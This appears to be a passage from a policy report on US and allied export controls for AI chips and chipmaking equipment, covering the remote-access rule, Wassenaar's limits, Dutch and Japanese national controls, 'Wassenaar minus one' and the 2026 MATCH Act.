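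The November 2026 rule tightened controls on another way to get computing power, renting chips over a network. The Bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. The new rule controls the chips according to whom the data centre will serve, without declaring renting to be an export. Data centres that already supply Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

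Officials will review these applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial a Chinese company faces if it buys its own chips in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security still gives the restrictions a broad purpose, which is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips. It mentions weapons of mass destruction among the dangers, alongside conventional weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, but an application can fall under the rule without evidence of any of them.

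The US government was itself divided over this tightening. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that it came out as President Trump was leaving for talks with Xi Jinping. Trump said that one side of his administration wanted to be friendly with China, the other wanted "a blowup", and both views were acceptable.

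The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had said in 2025 it would not enforce. AsiaOne reported that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had meanwhile gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. A presumption of denial for direct sales did little to limit the computing power that Chinese companies could rent.

The January concession and the November restriction are both in force. Together they let Washington decide how much computing power China gets and where, without committing to how far behind the United States China should be. Officials have also compromised nonproliferation policy for diplomatic reasons, as they did over Pakistan, but in that case they were setting aside an agreed standard. Chip controls have no such standard, and a president can change the intended gap from one meeting to the next.

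### An order that singled out no country

The United States treated AI models differently from chips in June 2026. The Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American AI company, to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The requirement applied equally to customers in London and Beijing. Anthropic withdrew the models, which became available again on 1 July.

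The order applied to a capability regardless of the recipient's nationality, except that it distinguished Americans from everyone else. This made it closer to nonproliferation than the chip rules are. But it was much harsher on friendly countries than nonproliferation usually is, because members of the nonproliferation regimes use licensing to let trusted buyers through. The chip rules, by contrast, let a Dutch company buy thousands of H200s for its own use without US permission, even though together those chips could train or run powerful models.

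US law also treats chips and models differently. The AI Diffusion Rule added an entry for model weights to the control list, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed it. The Commerce Department can still restrict particular models, as it did in June, but developers no longer have a threshold on the list for determining in advance when a model will need a licence.

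## Whether the existing regimes could run controls aimed at China

The United States can use its foreign direct product rule to stop a Dutch or Taiwanese firm from selling to China, but it would need the rule less if other suppliers' governments blocked the same sales themselves. Four groups of supplier countries already meet to coordinate export rules, but many American specialists think these groups cannot run controls aimed at China. Their objections concern the groups' mandates, procedures and membership, and each objection has a different remedy.

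One objection to using the existing regimes against China is that their members founded them for another purpose, which they could change only by agreeing on a new text. A second is that all members must consent to a decision, and they make most decisions only once a year. A third is that China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and its partner Russia belongs to every regime except the Australia Group. Every regime has at least one of these problems. The Australia Group includes neither China nor Russia, but it deals with chemical and biological weapons. Wassenaar covers computers and electronics, but Russia can block its decisions.

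### An additional regime

Kevin Wolf, the assistant secretary for US export administration from 2010 to 2017, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, proposed a fifth regime in the trade journal WorldECR (2022). A core group of "techno-democracies" would create it and keep the existing four regimes for their original purposes.

Earlier US administrations had failed to persuade allies to adopt controls with new purposes, partly because allied laws covered little beyond the regimes' lists. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the same allies changed their rules and restricted ordinary commercial goods to weaken Russia. Three months after the invasion, Wolf and Weinstein concluded that the allies could do this for other purposes too, but they expected the cooperation to fade unless governments gave it a permanent structure.

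The new regime would adopt nonproliferation controls that Russia was blocking in the old ones. It would also deal with problems that the old regimes were not designed for, including China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, Military-Civil Fusion, insecure supply chains and the use of commercial technology to abuse human rights. If Russia left the old regimes, they could adopt the blocked nonproliferation controls, but Chinese economic dominance would still fall outside Wassenaar's purpose, even if every remaining member were an American ally.

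Under the bargain Wolf and Weinstein propose, each member government would pass laws that let it control unlisted goods and target particular countries, and would hire more specialists. In return, members would remove most export restrictions on trade among themselves, and the United States would exempt their exports from most of its extraterritorial controls. That exemption could be very valuable to Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking equipment.

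They advise starting small, because governments that tried to do everything at once would probably fail. The allies would first write down what they had already agreed about Russia, then align their rules on unlisted goods for military users in countries under arms embargoes. Such a rule would be much narrower than the US chip controls introduced five months later, which apply even to factories that make phone processors.

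Wolf and Weinstein say the proposed regime must not become a tool of protectionism, and that members could tell a security control from a trade barrier if the regime's mandate were clear. But they also list this distinction among the questions that still need study. It would be especially hard to draw under Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, because any commercial success by a Chinese chipmaker narrows that lead. In a later article, they acknowledge that a new regime may take many years to create, and suggest that allies first agree on the legal powers and resources each export control agency needs.

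Other Americans share the diagnosis but prefer smaller groups. William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, argues in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* for "mini-regimes", each covering one technology and including only the few countries that produce it. Liza Tobin, formerly the National Security Council's China director, recommended much the same in November 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can't 'Adapt' to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says*. She also wanted to ban exports of certain technologies to all of China, because checks on individual buyers no longer worked there.

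A mini-regime suits chips better than most goods because so few countries make the essential parts, but chips can still reach China through countries that make none. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls and that nearly 150 have weak oversight. Six producers could agree quickly on what to withhold, but they would still need customs officers in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates to look for diverted chips.

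### Which regimes great-power rivalry undermines

Ford considers two of the four regimes, the NSG and the Australia Group, sound despite the rivalry with China and Russia, since even bitter rivals lose when another state acquires weapons of mass destruction. A new nuclear state reduces the power of the existing ones, gains a way to offset their stronger conventional forces, and adds another relationship in which a crisis could end in nuclear war. Both regimes also date from the Cold War, so their basic purpose has already survived one period of rivalry.

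Even so, Ford finds serious faults in the NSG. Its members have not agreed to require every buyer to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives international nuclear inspectors wider access. When he was writing, the United States and Japan insisted on it but China, Russia and South Korea did not, which gave the less demanding suppliers a commercial advantage. Since governments that share an aim have not agreed on this condition of sale, governments that disagree about China are unlikely to agree on controls aimed at it.

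Ford mainly criticizes the two regimes that control missiles and conventional technology, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and Wassenaar. He argues that both rest on the assumption that great-power rivalry was over. Western governments also hoped that membership would draw former communist countries towards Western norms, which is one reason Russia is a member. Ford says that now that rivalry has returned, these regimes may do harm as well as fail. Russia can benefit from trade among members, and the rules can make it harder to send advanced weapons to friendly countries that Russia threatens.

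This history fits Wassenaar better than the MTCR. Seven Western powers founded the MTCR in 1987, while the Soviet Union still existed, though Ford notes that tensions were already easing. His better reason for grouping the two regimes is that the missiles and drones the MTCR covers now matter in conventional war as well as nuclear war. Only his criticism of Wassenaar is directly relevant to AI chips.

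Ford proposes adding "sub-regimes", small groups of governments that share a strategic outlook and lead in a particular technology. For chip controls against China, he suggests the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Together they are home to TSMC, ASML and all three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Members would control exports by destination, with tight rules for rivals, loose ones for friends, and room to reward or punish countries in between. He would keep Wassenaar and the MTCR to slow the spread of weapons to terrorists and to states such as North Korea and Iran.

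A sub-regime like this would resemble CoCom, whose members eased their rules for China once it became useful against Moscow. Governments could not similarly adjust a neutral regime without abandoning its main principle, that a refusal depends on the buyer's conduct and the end use. Ford therefore has a strong case that Wassenaar is the wrong place for a policy of rewarding allies and weakening rivals, but his argument is weaker against using Wassenaar to agree on which chips need a licence.

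### Controls that resemble sanctions

Governments had begun to blur the line between export controls and sanctions before the US chip rules of 2022. Stewart (2022), in *Export Control and Emerging Technology Control in an Era of Strategic Competition*, a paper for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes how rivalry was making export controls less neutral between countries and more like sanctions. More than 30 governments had promised similar controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and Stewart thought this existing group might coordinate later measures. He asks whether the regimes can work with Russia and China as members, but takes no firm position on creating a new one.

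Sanctions normally end when the target changes its behaviour, so an institution that runs them needs a way to name a target, state what it must do and lift the sanctions once it complies. None of the four regimes has such a procedure. Even if one did, no change in China's conduct would end a policy meant to keep it as far behind as possible.

Stewart also doubted that officials could usefully control AI by controlling hardware. In March 2022 he called the hardware used to train AI "relatively generic and ubiquitous". He recommended controls on training data and finished models developed for specific military purposes, along with scrutiny of large purchases of processors for supercomputers. Seven months later, US officials defined AI chips by their performance. A control list can therefore describe these chips, but not by any feature that only a weapon needs.

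### What Wassenaar's members could do under their present mandate

Defenders of Wassenaar can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that its mandate allows a list entry for AI chips. Such an entry would name no country. Wassenaar's commitment to target no state covers only joint action, so the Netherlands, Japan and the United States could each refuse Chinese orders without breaching it.

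Members would still have to justify the entry by the chips' military importance. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems from the list because these no longer had military significance. Advanced AI chips would easily pass that test, since armed forces use them for intelligence analysis, weapons design and planning. A particular threshold would be harder to justify. American officials can set theirs with the commercial frontier in mind, whereas Wassenaar's experts would have to explain why a chip just above the threshold matters to an army and one just below it does not.

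Members could also argue that China's build-up is one of the "destabilising accumulations" that they promised to prevent. In 1998 they adopted questions for judging such cases, published in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018). One is whether there is a clearly identifiable risk that a state would "assert by force a territorial claim". Others are whether its neighbours would see the build-up as a threat, whether new technology would give its forces a substantial advantage, and whether an import would endanger the exporter's own forces or those of its allies.

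These questions can apply to large states as well as small ones. A government that fears an attack on Taiwan could answer several of them in ways that support restraint in exports to China. The questions also cover military technology that a state develops itself, so officials could consider China's own chip industry when judging whether imports would add to a dangerous build-up.

The argument has limits. The 1998 questions are mainly about conventional weapons, and members do not have to act on the answers. Answering them also requires officials to compare a build-up with the state's legitimate defence needs, and governments that trade heavily with China may judge those needs generously. Above all, a finding that China's military build-up is destabilising would justify withholding chips from its armed forces and their suppliers, but not from a Chinese online shop, unless members also accepted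 that Military-Civil Fusion makes civilian and military buyers impossible to separate.

The present mandate therefore allows something like CoCom's strategic embargo, but not a policy of keeping China's whole AI industry behind. The American think tank CNAS (2023) describes regimes such as Wassenaar as too narrow to deal with Military-Civil Fusion. That is true of joint action against China as a country but less true of a control list, because members can list an item with civilian uses and let each government judge what the buyer will do with it.

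### Evidence that the regimes still work

Before 2022, the regimes' members could agree to control new technologies even with Russia taking part. Wolf and Weinstein report in WorldECR that the first Trump administration persuaded the regimes to control 37 emerging technologies. The invasion of Ukraine made agreement much harder. Brockmann and Héau write in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that in 2023 Russia was preventing agreement on future chairs and on public statements after annual meetings. Russia had also reportedly blocked US proposals for controls on certain quantum technologies.

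The Dutch government planned that year to propose Wassenaar controls on machines for making advanced chips, based on national controls it had announced in March. Its trade minister expected that Russia might block the proposal. Russia has a stake in such questions because its army needs foreign chips and its partner China wants the machines.

Members still agreed on smaller changes. In 2023 they added controls on equipment for making certain electronic components and updated those on high-performance electronics. In 2025 they revised entries for lasers, imaging sensors and ceramic composites, among others. The technical groups still function, but their agreement on changes that Russia accepts is poor evidence that they could agree on an entry meant to hold back Russia or China.

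Wassenaar discussions have had effects outside the formal decisions. According to SIPRI, the regime gave members a forum for discussing controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Members failed to list several major items, but individual governments and the EU later controlled them. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of states were adopting such controls by 2025 because of Russia's veto.

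The Wassenaar talks do not explain all of these controls, because at least two of the most important suppliers of chipmaking machines acted first. The United States had already imposed its chip rules in October 2022, and the Dutch government announced its national controls before it planned to raise the subject there. The talks probably did more for governments that followed later, which could adopt a text that experts had already examined instead of drafting their own.

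SIPRI also notes that proposals for replacement arrangements have won little support, and takes this as a sign of the regimes' unique role. Another explanation is that the United States had less need of a new institution because it obtained the chip controls it most wanted by negotiating with a few governments. European allies are also wary of a new coalition that might openly target China, according to CSIS, because Beijing could retaliate against their trade and investment. The lack of a replacement shows that governments value the old regimes enough to keep them, but it does not show that these regimes could run chip controls.

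*COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM* (1997), a study by Richard Cupitt and Suzette Grillot that Stewart cites, found that cooperation among CoCom's members outlived the committee. This supports both sides of the dispute. If habits and contacts between officials matter more than formal rules, governments that work together in Wassenaar may cooperate on China without rewriting its mandate, but they may equally cooperate without Wassenaar. The study appeared only three years after CoCom closed, so it cannot show how long such habits last when the members no longer share an enemy.

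The United States is responsible for some of the regimes' present weakness. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its officials' contact with foreign governments. SIPRI now describes the United States as "until recently" a leading member of the regimes. Voting reform could not make Wassenaar useful for chip controls if the United States, which wants those controls most, stopped sending experts to argue for them.

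### What would carry over to chip controls

A regime does several separate jobs, and some would carry over to controls aimed at China much better than others.

Experts from Wassenaar's member states know how to write technical descriptions that customs officers and exporters in many countries can apply. CSIS mentions Taiwan, Singapore and Israel among the non-members that have adopted controls similar to Wassenaar's. For chips, technical lists are probably the most useful thing Wassenaar can offer, because exporters in every country would work from the same definition.

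Wassenaar's slowness is a serious weakness. Its members hold one decision-making meeting a year, and CSIS reports that they can take up to three years to add a technology. When Nvidia designed the H800 to fit under the US limits of October 2022, American officials closed the gap a year later. If Wassenaar's members had needed three years to make the same correction, the H800 would have remained uncontrolled until October 2025. They might correct an existing entry faster than they can add a new one, but redesigning a chip would still be easier than getting 42 governments to change the entry.

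The delay comes from disagreement among Wassenaar's members as well as from the consensus rule. CoCom also required unanimity, but its members met every week and could work that way because they broadly agreed about whom they were restricting. Wassenaar's members could meet more often too, but that would achieve little while one of them opposes the purpose of a new control.

Russia's veto is also less decisive than it seems, because Wassenaar's lists are not legally binding. If the other 41 members write the same description of a chip into their national laws, the control has the same legal force in those countries as one that all 42 had approved. But the control would lack the regime's formal endorsement, which many other states rely on when they update their own lists. Governments acting separately may also adopt slightly different versions, and exporters can exploit the differences.

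Members exchange information about risky destinations, front companies and attempts to buy goods illegally. This practice would apply easily to chips, since smugglers can buy through shell companies in several countries and each government sees only part of the pattern. The members' enforcement guidelines already encourage them to share details of suspicious buyers and brokers.

At present, however, Russia would receive whatever members told the whole group. The Scowcroft issue brief *Export Controls Beyond Security* says that Russia has reportedly used the regimes' information-sharing to gather intelligence. The brief is a weak source for such a serious charge, but members have good reason to be careful anyway, because Moscow could warn Beijing which companies they suspected. They can avoid the problem by sharing sensitive information bilaterally, which the guidelines allow. Using the exchange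 for controls aimed at China is therefore politically awkward but possible.

The Wassenaar Arrangement requires members to report when they transfer, or refuse to transfer, certain dual-use items. Under its founding rules (1996), a government that approves essentially the same sale within three years of another member's refusal must tell all the other members, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60.

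Suppose the Netherlands refused to license the sale of a chipmaking machine to a Chinese factory, and another Wassenaar member licensed an equivalent machine a week later. Wassenaar's rules would allow the second government to tell the Dutch two months after its decision, when the machine could already be in China. In the Australia Group or the MTCR, it would have had to consult the Dutch before approving the sale. Wassenaar's notices might embarrass a government that often takes orders its partners have refused, but they do not prevent it from approving the sales.

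Members could borrow the stricter rule, a duty to consult, without naming China, because it applies to every destination. That would improve chip controls, but members would need consensus to adopt it, and the government that wants to sell would still make the final decision.

**Coordinated refusal** is the job that joint denial of chips to China depends on most, and Wassenaar does not do it at all. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* points out that members have no tools within the arrangement to make one another conform. It cites Project 909, China's effort in the 1990s to build up its own chipmaking. Companies in Japan, the Netherlands and Germany quickly sold China sensitive equipment while US regulators were still discussing whether to license American firms to do so.

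In 2022 the allies agreed on a common policy of denying licences for exports of controlled goods to Russia, according to *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the United Kingdom Parliament Committees*. Until then each government had used its own discretion. They coordinated outside the regimes, in response to an invasion that most of them saw as a direct threat. The example shows that governments can refuse licences together without a formal institution, but they need a shared judgement about the target, and the allies have not reached one about China.

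### If Russia left Wassenaar

Imagining Wassenaar without Russia helps separate the problems Russia causes from those caused by Wassenaar's own rules. Russia would have to leave voluntarily, and it has no reason to. Members have no procedure for expelling it, and Reinsch expects that several others would object to an attempt. But suppose the remaining 41 members met without Russia and considered two proposals. One would add AI chips to the list for every destination, and the other would commit all members to refuse those chips to China.

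| Obstacle | Listing AI chips | Joint refusal to China |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's veto | Gone | Gone |
| Vetoes by the other members | Possible, though the entry names no country | Likely, since the decision names China |
| Slow yearly cycle | Remains | Remains |
| Promises not to target a state or impede genuine civil trade | No obstacle | Remain |
| National discretion over licences | No obstacle | Remains |
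| Taiwan's absence | Minor if Taiwan follows the list | Serious, since TSMC makes the leading chips |

The proposal to list AI chips would have a good chance. Of the 41 governments, 26 belong to the EU, whose control list already includes some advanced computing chips. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and Norway have also tightened their own controls on advanced technologies outside the regime. These 32 governments have at least shown that they will go beyond what Russia allows. The other nine are Argentina, India, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. Any member could still block the entry, and a government that accepts controls on quantum computers or chipmaking machines may not want one on AI chips.

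South Korea would matter most among the nine because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's high-bandwidth memory. India might object on other grounds, since it was a target of technology controls for decades and an entry covering every destination would require licences for its own purchases too. The United States could reassure both governments by promising to approve their orders readily, as members of the regimes already do for trusted buyers.

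The proposal for joint refusal would fare much worse. Members would have to amend the founding text, because a collective ban on sales to China contradicts its neutrality and its commitment not to interfere with genuine civil trade. They would also have to give up national discretion over licences, which friendly governments value for reasons unrelated to Russia. Even then, the decision would not bind Taiwan. A small producer group like the one Ford and Reinsch propose could include Taiwan and leave out governments with little to contribute on chips.

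The Australia Group partly tests this reasoning, because it has always worked without Russia. Brockmann and Héau report that in 2023 its chair issued a full statement after the annual meeting, while the NSG and the MTCR failed to agree on theirs. Russia's absence does seem to make routine decisions easier, though the group also avoids disputes over leadership because Australia is its permanent chair. But each member still makes its own licensing decisions, and nothing obliges them all to refuse the same buyer. If governments that broadly agree about chemical and biological weapons have kept that power, Wassenaar's members are unlikely to give it up over China.

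## How allied governments restrict chip technology without naming China

Wassenaar lets each government decide which exports to refuse, so a joint policy towards China depends on what Dutch, Japanese or South Korean law allows officials to block. Most allies wrote their export control laws to implement the four regimes' lists, and let officials restrict unlisted goods mainly when they might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military purposes. A minister who wants to slow a rival's chip industry may find that the law does not cover this purpose, and an exporter that loses a large order has good reason to challenge the refusal.

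The Netherlands and Japan have added chipmaking machines to their national control lists, which name no country but let officials refuse Chinese orders.

### The Dutch rule on lithography machines

A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on silicon, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), while its older ones use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), which has a longer wavelength. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, can still make advanced chips if the factory prints a layer in several passes.

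Wassenaar's list covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that immersion machines fall just outside this limit because they use light of exactly 193 nanometres. The entry also covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, but its formula for feature size ignores the finer patterns that a factory can make with repeated passes, so the list covers only extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines.

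The export control list entry for EUV machines applies to all countries, but in 2019 the Dutch government stopped granting licences to export them to China. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there, though chipmakers in other countries continued to buy them. The entry had become a complete ban for China without any change to its wording.

In January 2023 the United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan that went beyond EUV. US officials wanted both countries to stop selling China their best DUV machines too, and to keep Dutch and Japanese firms from selling it substitutes for the American equipment it could no longer buy. The two countries had made more than 99% of the world's main lithography machines in 2019, so no other supplier could easily take over their sales.

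The Dutch government needed a legal basis for controlling DUV machines. The EU can prohibit exports, but only if all its member states agree. Article 4 of its dual-use regulation also lets a single state control unlisted items if they are or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that carry them. In early 2023 CSIS expected the Dutch to use this article, and thought US officials were stressing China's use of supercomputers to develop weapons partly to remind the Dutch that they could use it.

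The Dutch government cited Article 9 when it issued its Regulation on Advanced Production Equipment for Semiconductors in June 2023. Article 9 allows national controls on unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, so the government did not have to argue that a machine in a Chinese chip factory might contribute to a nuclear weapon. According to CSIS's later comparison of allied laws, allied governments generally reject the American view that helping such a factory could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction.

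Public security is a broader ground for restricting exports than weapons of mass destruction, but it does not obviously cover keeping a commercial lead. A Dutch minister can argue that advanced chips would strengthen a hostile army, but would struggle to call a Chinese phone maker's growing market share a threat to public security. This distinction matters less in practice than in law, because the same machine can make chips for both, and refusing to export it on military grounds also holds back the phone maker.

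European politicians spoke openly about China, though the law did not name it. In February 2023 Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, wrote that he could not see "how this will be China's century". Thierry Breton, an EU commissioner, said around the same time, "We cannot allow China to access the most advanced technologies". Both statements came months before the Dutch rule, but statements like these left little doubt about which country Europeans had in mind.

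The Dutch government expanded its controls on chipmaking equipment in September 2024. It is hard to judge how strictly it applies them, because it can switch from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. Licensing could still be strict, since Chinese factories can buy older machines that the controls do not cover. But sales on that scale show that the Dutch were still far from treating China as the allies treat Russia.

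### Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment

Japan and the Netherlands both announced their plans in March 2023. Japan required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment under its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Japanese firms make a wider range of machines than ASML. They dominate the markets for the electron-beam tools used to make the master patterns and for equipment that handles resist, the light-sensitive coating on which a lithography machine prints.

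Japanese officials did not adopt a presumption of denial, according to a July 2023 Reuters report that CSIS cites. They could therefore approve a sale to a Chinese factory even if American officials would almost certainly refuse it.

The Japanese controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, nine and eleven months after the American rules. Chinese companies used the time to stockpile. China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Some of this 72% rise may reflect ordinary growth in China's chip industry, but buyers had months of public warning that the best machines would soon need a licence.

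### What allied law lacks

In a March 2025 comparison, CSIS found that allies could generally add chips and chipmaking machines to their own control lists but lacked most of the other powers the United States uses against China.

| US power | What allies could do in early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Control items that no regime has listed | Generally the same |
| Restrict sales to named companies | The EU has to use sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers |
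| Restrict unlisted items for a chosen end use | Only for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, with a possible exception in the EU |
| Restrict citizens' work for foreign chip factories | Not under export control law, which covers only work on weapons of mass destruction |
| Restrict advanced chips for the whole of China | No equivalent, except partly in Taiwan |
| Control foreign-made goods that use domestic technology | No meaningful equivalent |

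At the time of the comparison, no ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip companies the way the United States does through its Entity List, a register of foreign buyers that need a licence. Japan's list, for example, covers only foreign companies and institutions involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

Kevin Wolf told a US Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal with the Netherlands and Japan would not restrict Dutch and Japanese citizens' work for advanced Chinese chipmakers, or specifically control sales to Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking machines. Dutch and Japanese firms could therefore keep supplying Chinese factories with parts and services that their American competitors had to withhold.

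A national list also has little effect on production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese firms responded by moving production of the chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea. Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule that it could use to stop them.

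CSIS concludes that allies' willingness to act and capacity to enforce controls, as well as gaps in their legal powers, help explain why they have done less than the United States. The timing of the 2023 rules supports this, because both governments used existing laws and so could have acted earlier. CSIS leaves open whether they delayed because American diplomacy was poor or because they did not want to act.

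South Korea has repeatedly used a law on protecting industrial technology to keep its companies from moving know-how to China, even where there was no direct link to weapons. The government's aim was to protect the competitiveness of South Korean industry. Officials who cannot use export control law for such a purpose may be able to use another statute.

### "Wassenaar minus one"

After Russia's veto made new Wassenaar entries difficult, members began adopting matching controls on their own. Officials and analysts call this approach "Wassenaar minus one". Participating governments write similar technical descriptions into their national lists, with no charter, secretariat or voting.

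According to CSIS's account of the strategy, most of these changes came in 2024. France added controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February, Britain followed in March with a list that also covered additive manufacturing, and Canada acted in June. Italy, Spain, Australia and Norway also changed their rules that year, and Japan and the Netherlands extended theirs. The British government said it wanted to address weaknesses in the multilateral system, and Japan said it was supplementing Wassenaar.

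In September 2024 the United States gave other governments a reason to join by creating a licence exception. It lets American firms export certain controlled technologies without an individual licence to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified at first: Japan, Australia and nine in Europe. The exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for all of them.

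The exception lists friendly countries rather than adversaries. A Japanese laboratory can get American quantum equipment more easily because Japan controls the same equipment, while a Chinese laboratory still needs a licence. This benefit may not persuade a government to adopt matching controls if it expects to lose more from restricting sales to China than it would gain from easier trade with the United States. CSIS notes that if allies do not adopt them, Washington may go back to imposing its own rules on their companies.

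Within the EU, separate national control lists leave a gap. A machine that needs an export licence in France can move freely to another member state, and a dealer there may be able to export it without one. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, cited this problem when he called for a single set of EU controls. Industry groups also wanted more uniform controls but disagreed about how to get them. The German engineering association VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 companies, urged governments to apply the proposals discussed in Wassenaar even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish industry groups preferred a separate EU regime.

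The EU found a way to expand its export control list without a formal Wassenaar decision. In May 2024 its governments discussed adding items that matched "commitments accepted by member states" in the regimes, even if Russia had blocked their formal listing. The EU's 2025 list update included several such items. Once an item is on the common list, exporters in every member state need a licence to export it. National officials still decide whether to grant the licence, so the 27 governments can follow different policies on exports to China.

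### The coalition that named Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the allies named Russia as the target of their restrictions and agreed to refuse licences. All EU member states consented to new export restrictions, a unanimity that CSIS calls rare. Sanctions law also let them name individual Russian companies, which EU export control law does not allow.

European governments therefore have a legal way to restrict a named country and its companies, but they have not agreed to use it against China. CSIS predicted in early 2023 that Europe would dramatically reassess its relations with China if Beijing sent lethal aid to Russia's army. On that view, European governments might name China for something it did, as they named Russia, but they have shown much less interest in doing so to preserve an American lead.

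When allied governments name the target of their export controls, they also have to state what they are doing, which makes it easier for them to check on one another. The Dutch and Japanese rules do not name China, so US officials may know which machines need a licence but not how many licences their allies will grant.

### The MATCH Act

Many members of the US Congress want to replace this uncertainty with a deadline. In April 2026 they introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would press the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers of chipmaking equipment to match American restrictions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics' legislative tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*.

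The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version offered in committee, would give US officials 90 days to identify "chokepoint" machines, broadly those that China and other countries of concern cannot make in quantity at a comparable standard. Officials would meanwhile ask allies to control exports of these machines to every buyer in those countries, apply a presumption of denial to a wide range of goods for advanced chip factories there, and require licences for servicing.

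The Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to the exports of any ally that had not complied after 240 days, or up to 300 with a waiver. Other versions of the bill give allies only 150 days. The office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the sponsors, says the bill also covers every facility run by five named Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

The House text would not require allies to copy these names into their own laws. It accepts "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect", so a Dutch list that mentions no country could satisfy it if Dutch officials refused the same orders. But the bill would have US agencies monitor the results. If an ally weakened its controls, even in how it handled licences, the US would have to reimpose its own within 60 days. The Netherlands could keep its neutral wording but would lose much of the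 discretion that wording allows.

Compliance could also be legally difficult. Article 9 lets the Dutch list particular machines, but to comply with the House text they would have to require licences for almost anything bound for certain factories, and for servicing equipment already there. The EU's powers over unlisted goods and services mostly concern weapons and military uses. The Dutch might therefore need new legislation or unanimous EU sanctions, and 150 days is very little time for either.

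Servicing could matter more than new sales. Dutch and Japanese companies are still allowed to service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but American companies are not. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts expect the machines to stop working within a year without this servicing. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because many of the service engineers are Chinese and could join the factories. Spare parts would be harder to replace, especially for lithography machines, where Chinese suppliers are furthest behind.

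The bill is close to becoming law but has not yet passed. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it and other chip measures to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. It also reports that negotiators softened the bill's ban on servicing restricted machines in China, so that companies would instead need US permission. The version Faisal describes gives allies 150 days, so if the president signed it on 20 December, the deadline would fall on 19 May 2027. That delay would give Chinese companies another chance to stockpile.

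IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. His argument about the long-term effect is serious, but his company is defending one of its largest markets.

The Dutch government objects mainly to another country deciding its export rules. Its foreign ministry said in November that each country sets its own rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". According to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The outlet is Chinese state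 media and has an interest in exaggerating the dispute, but the ministry made the same objection in its own statement.

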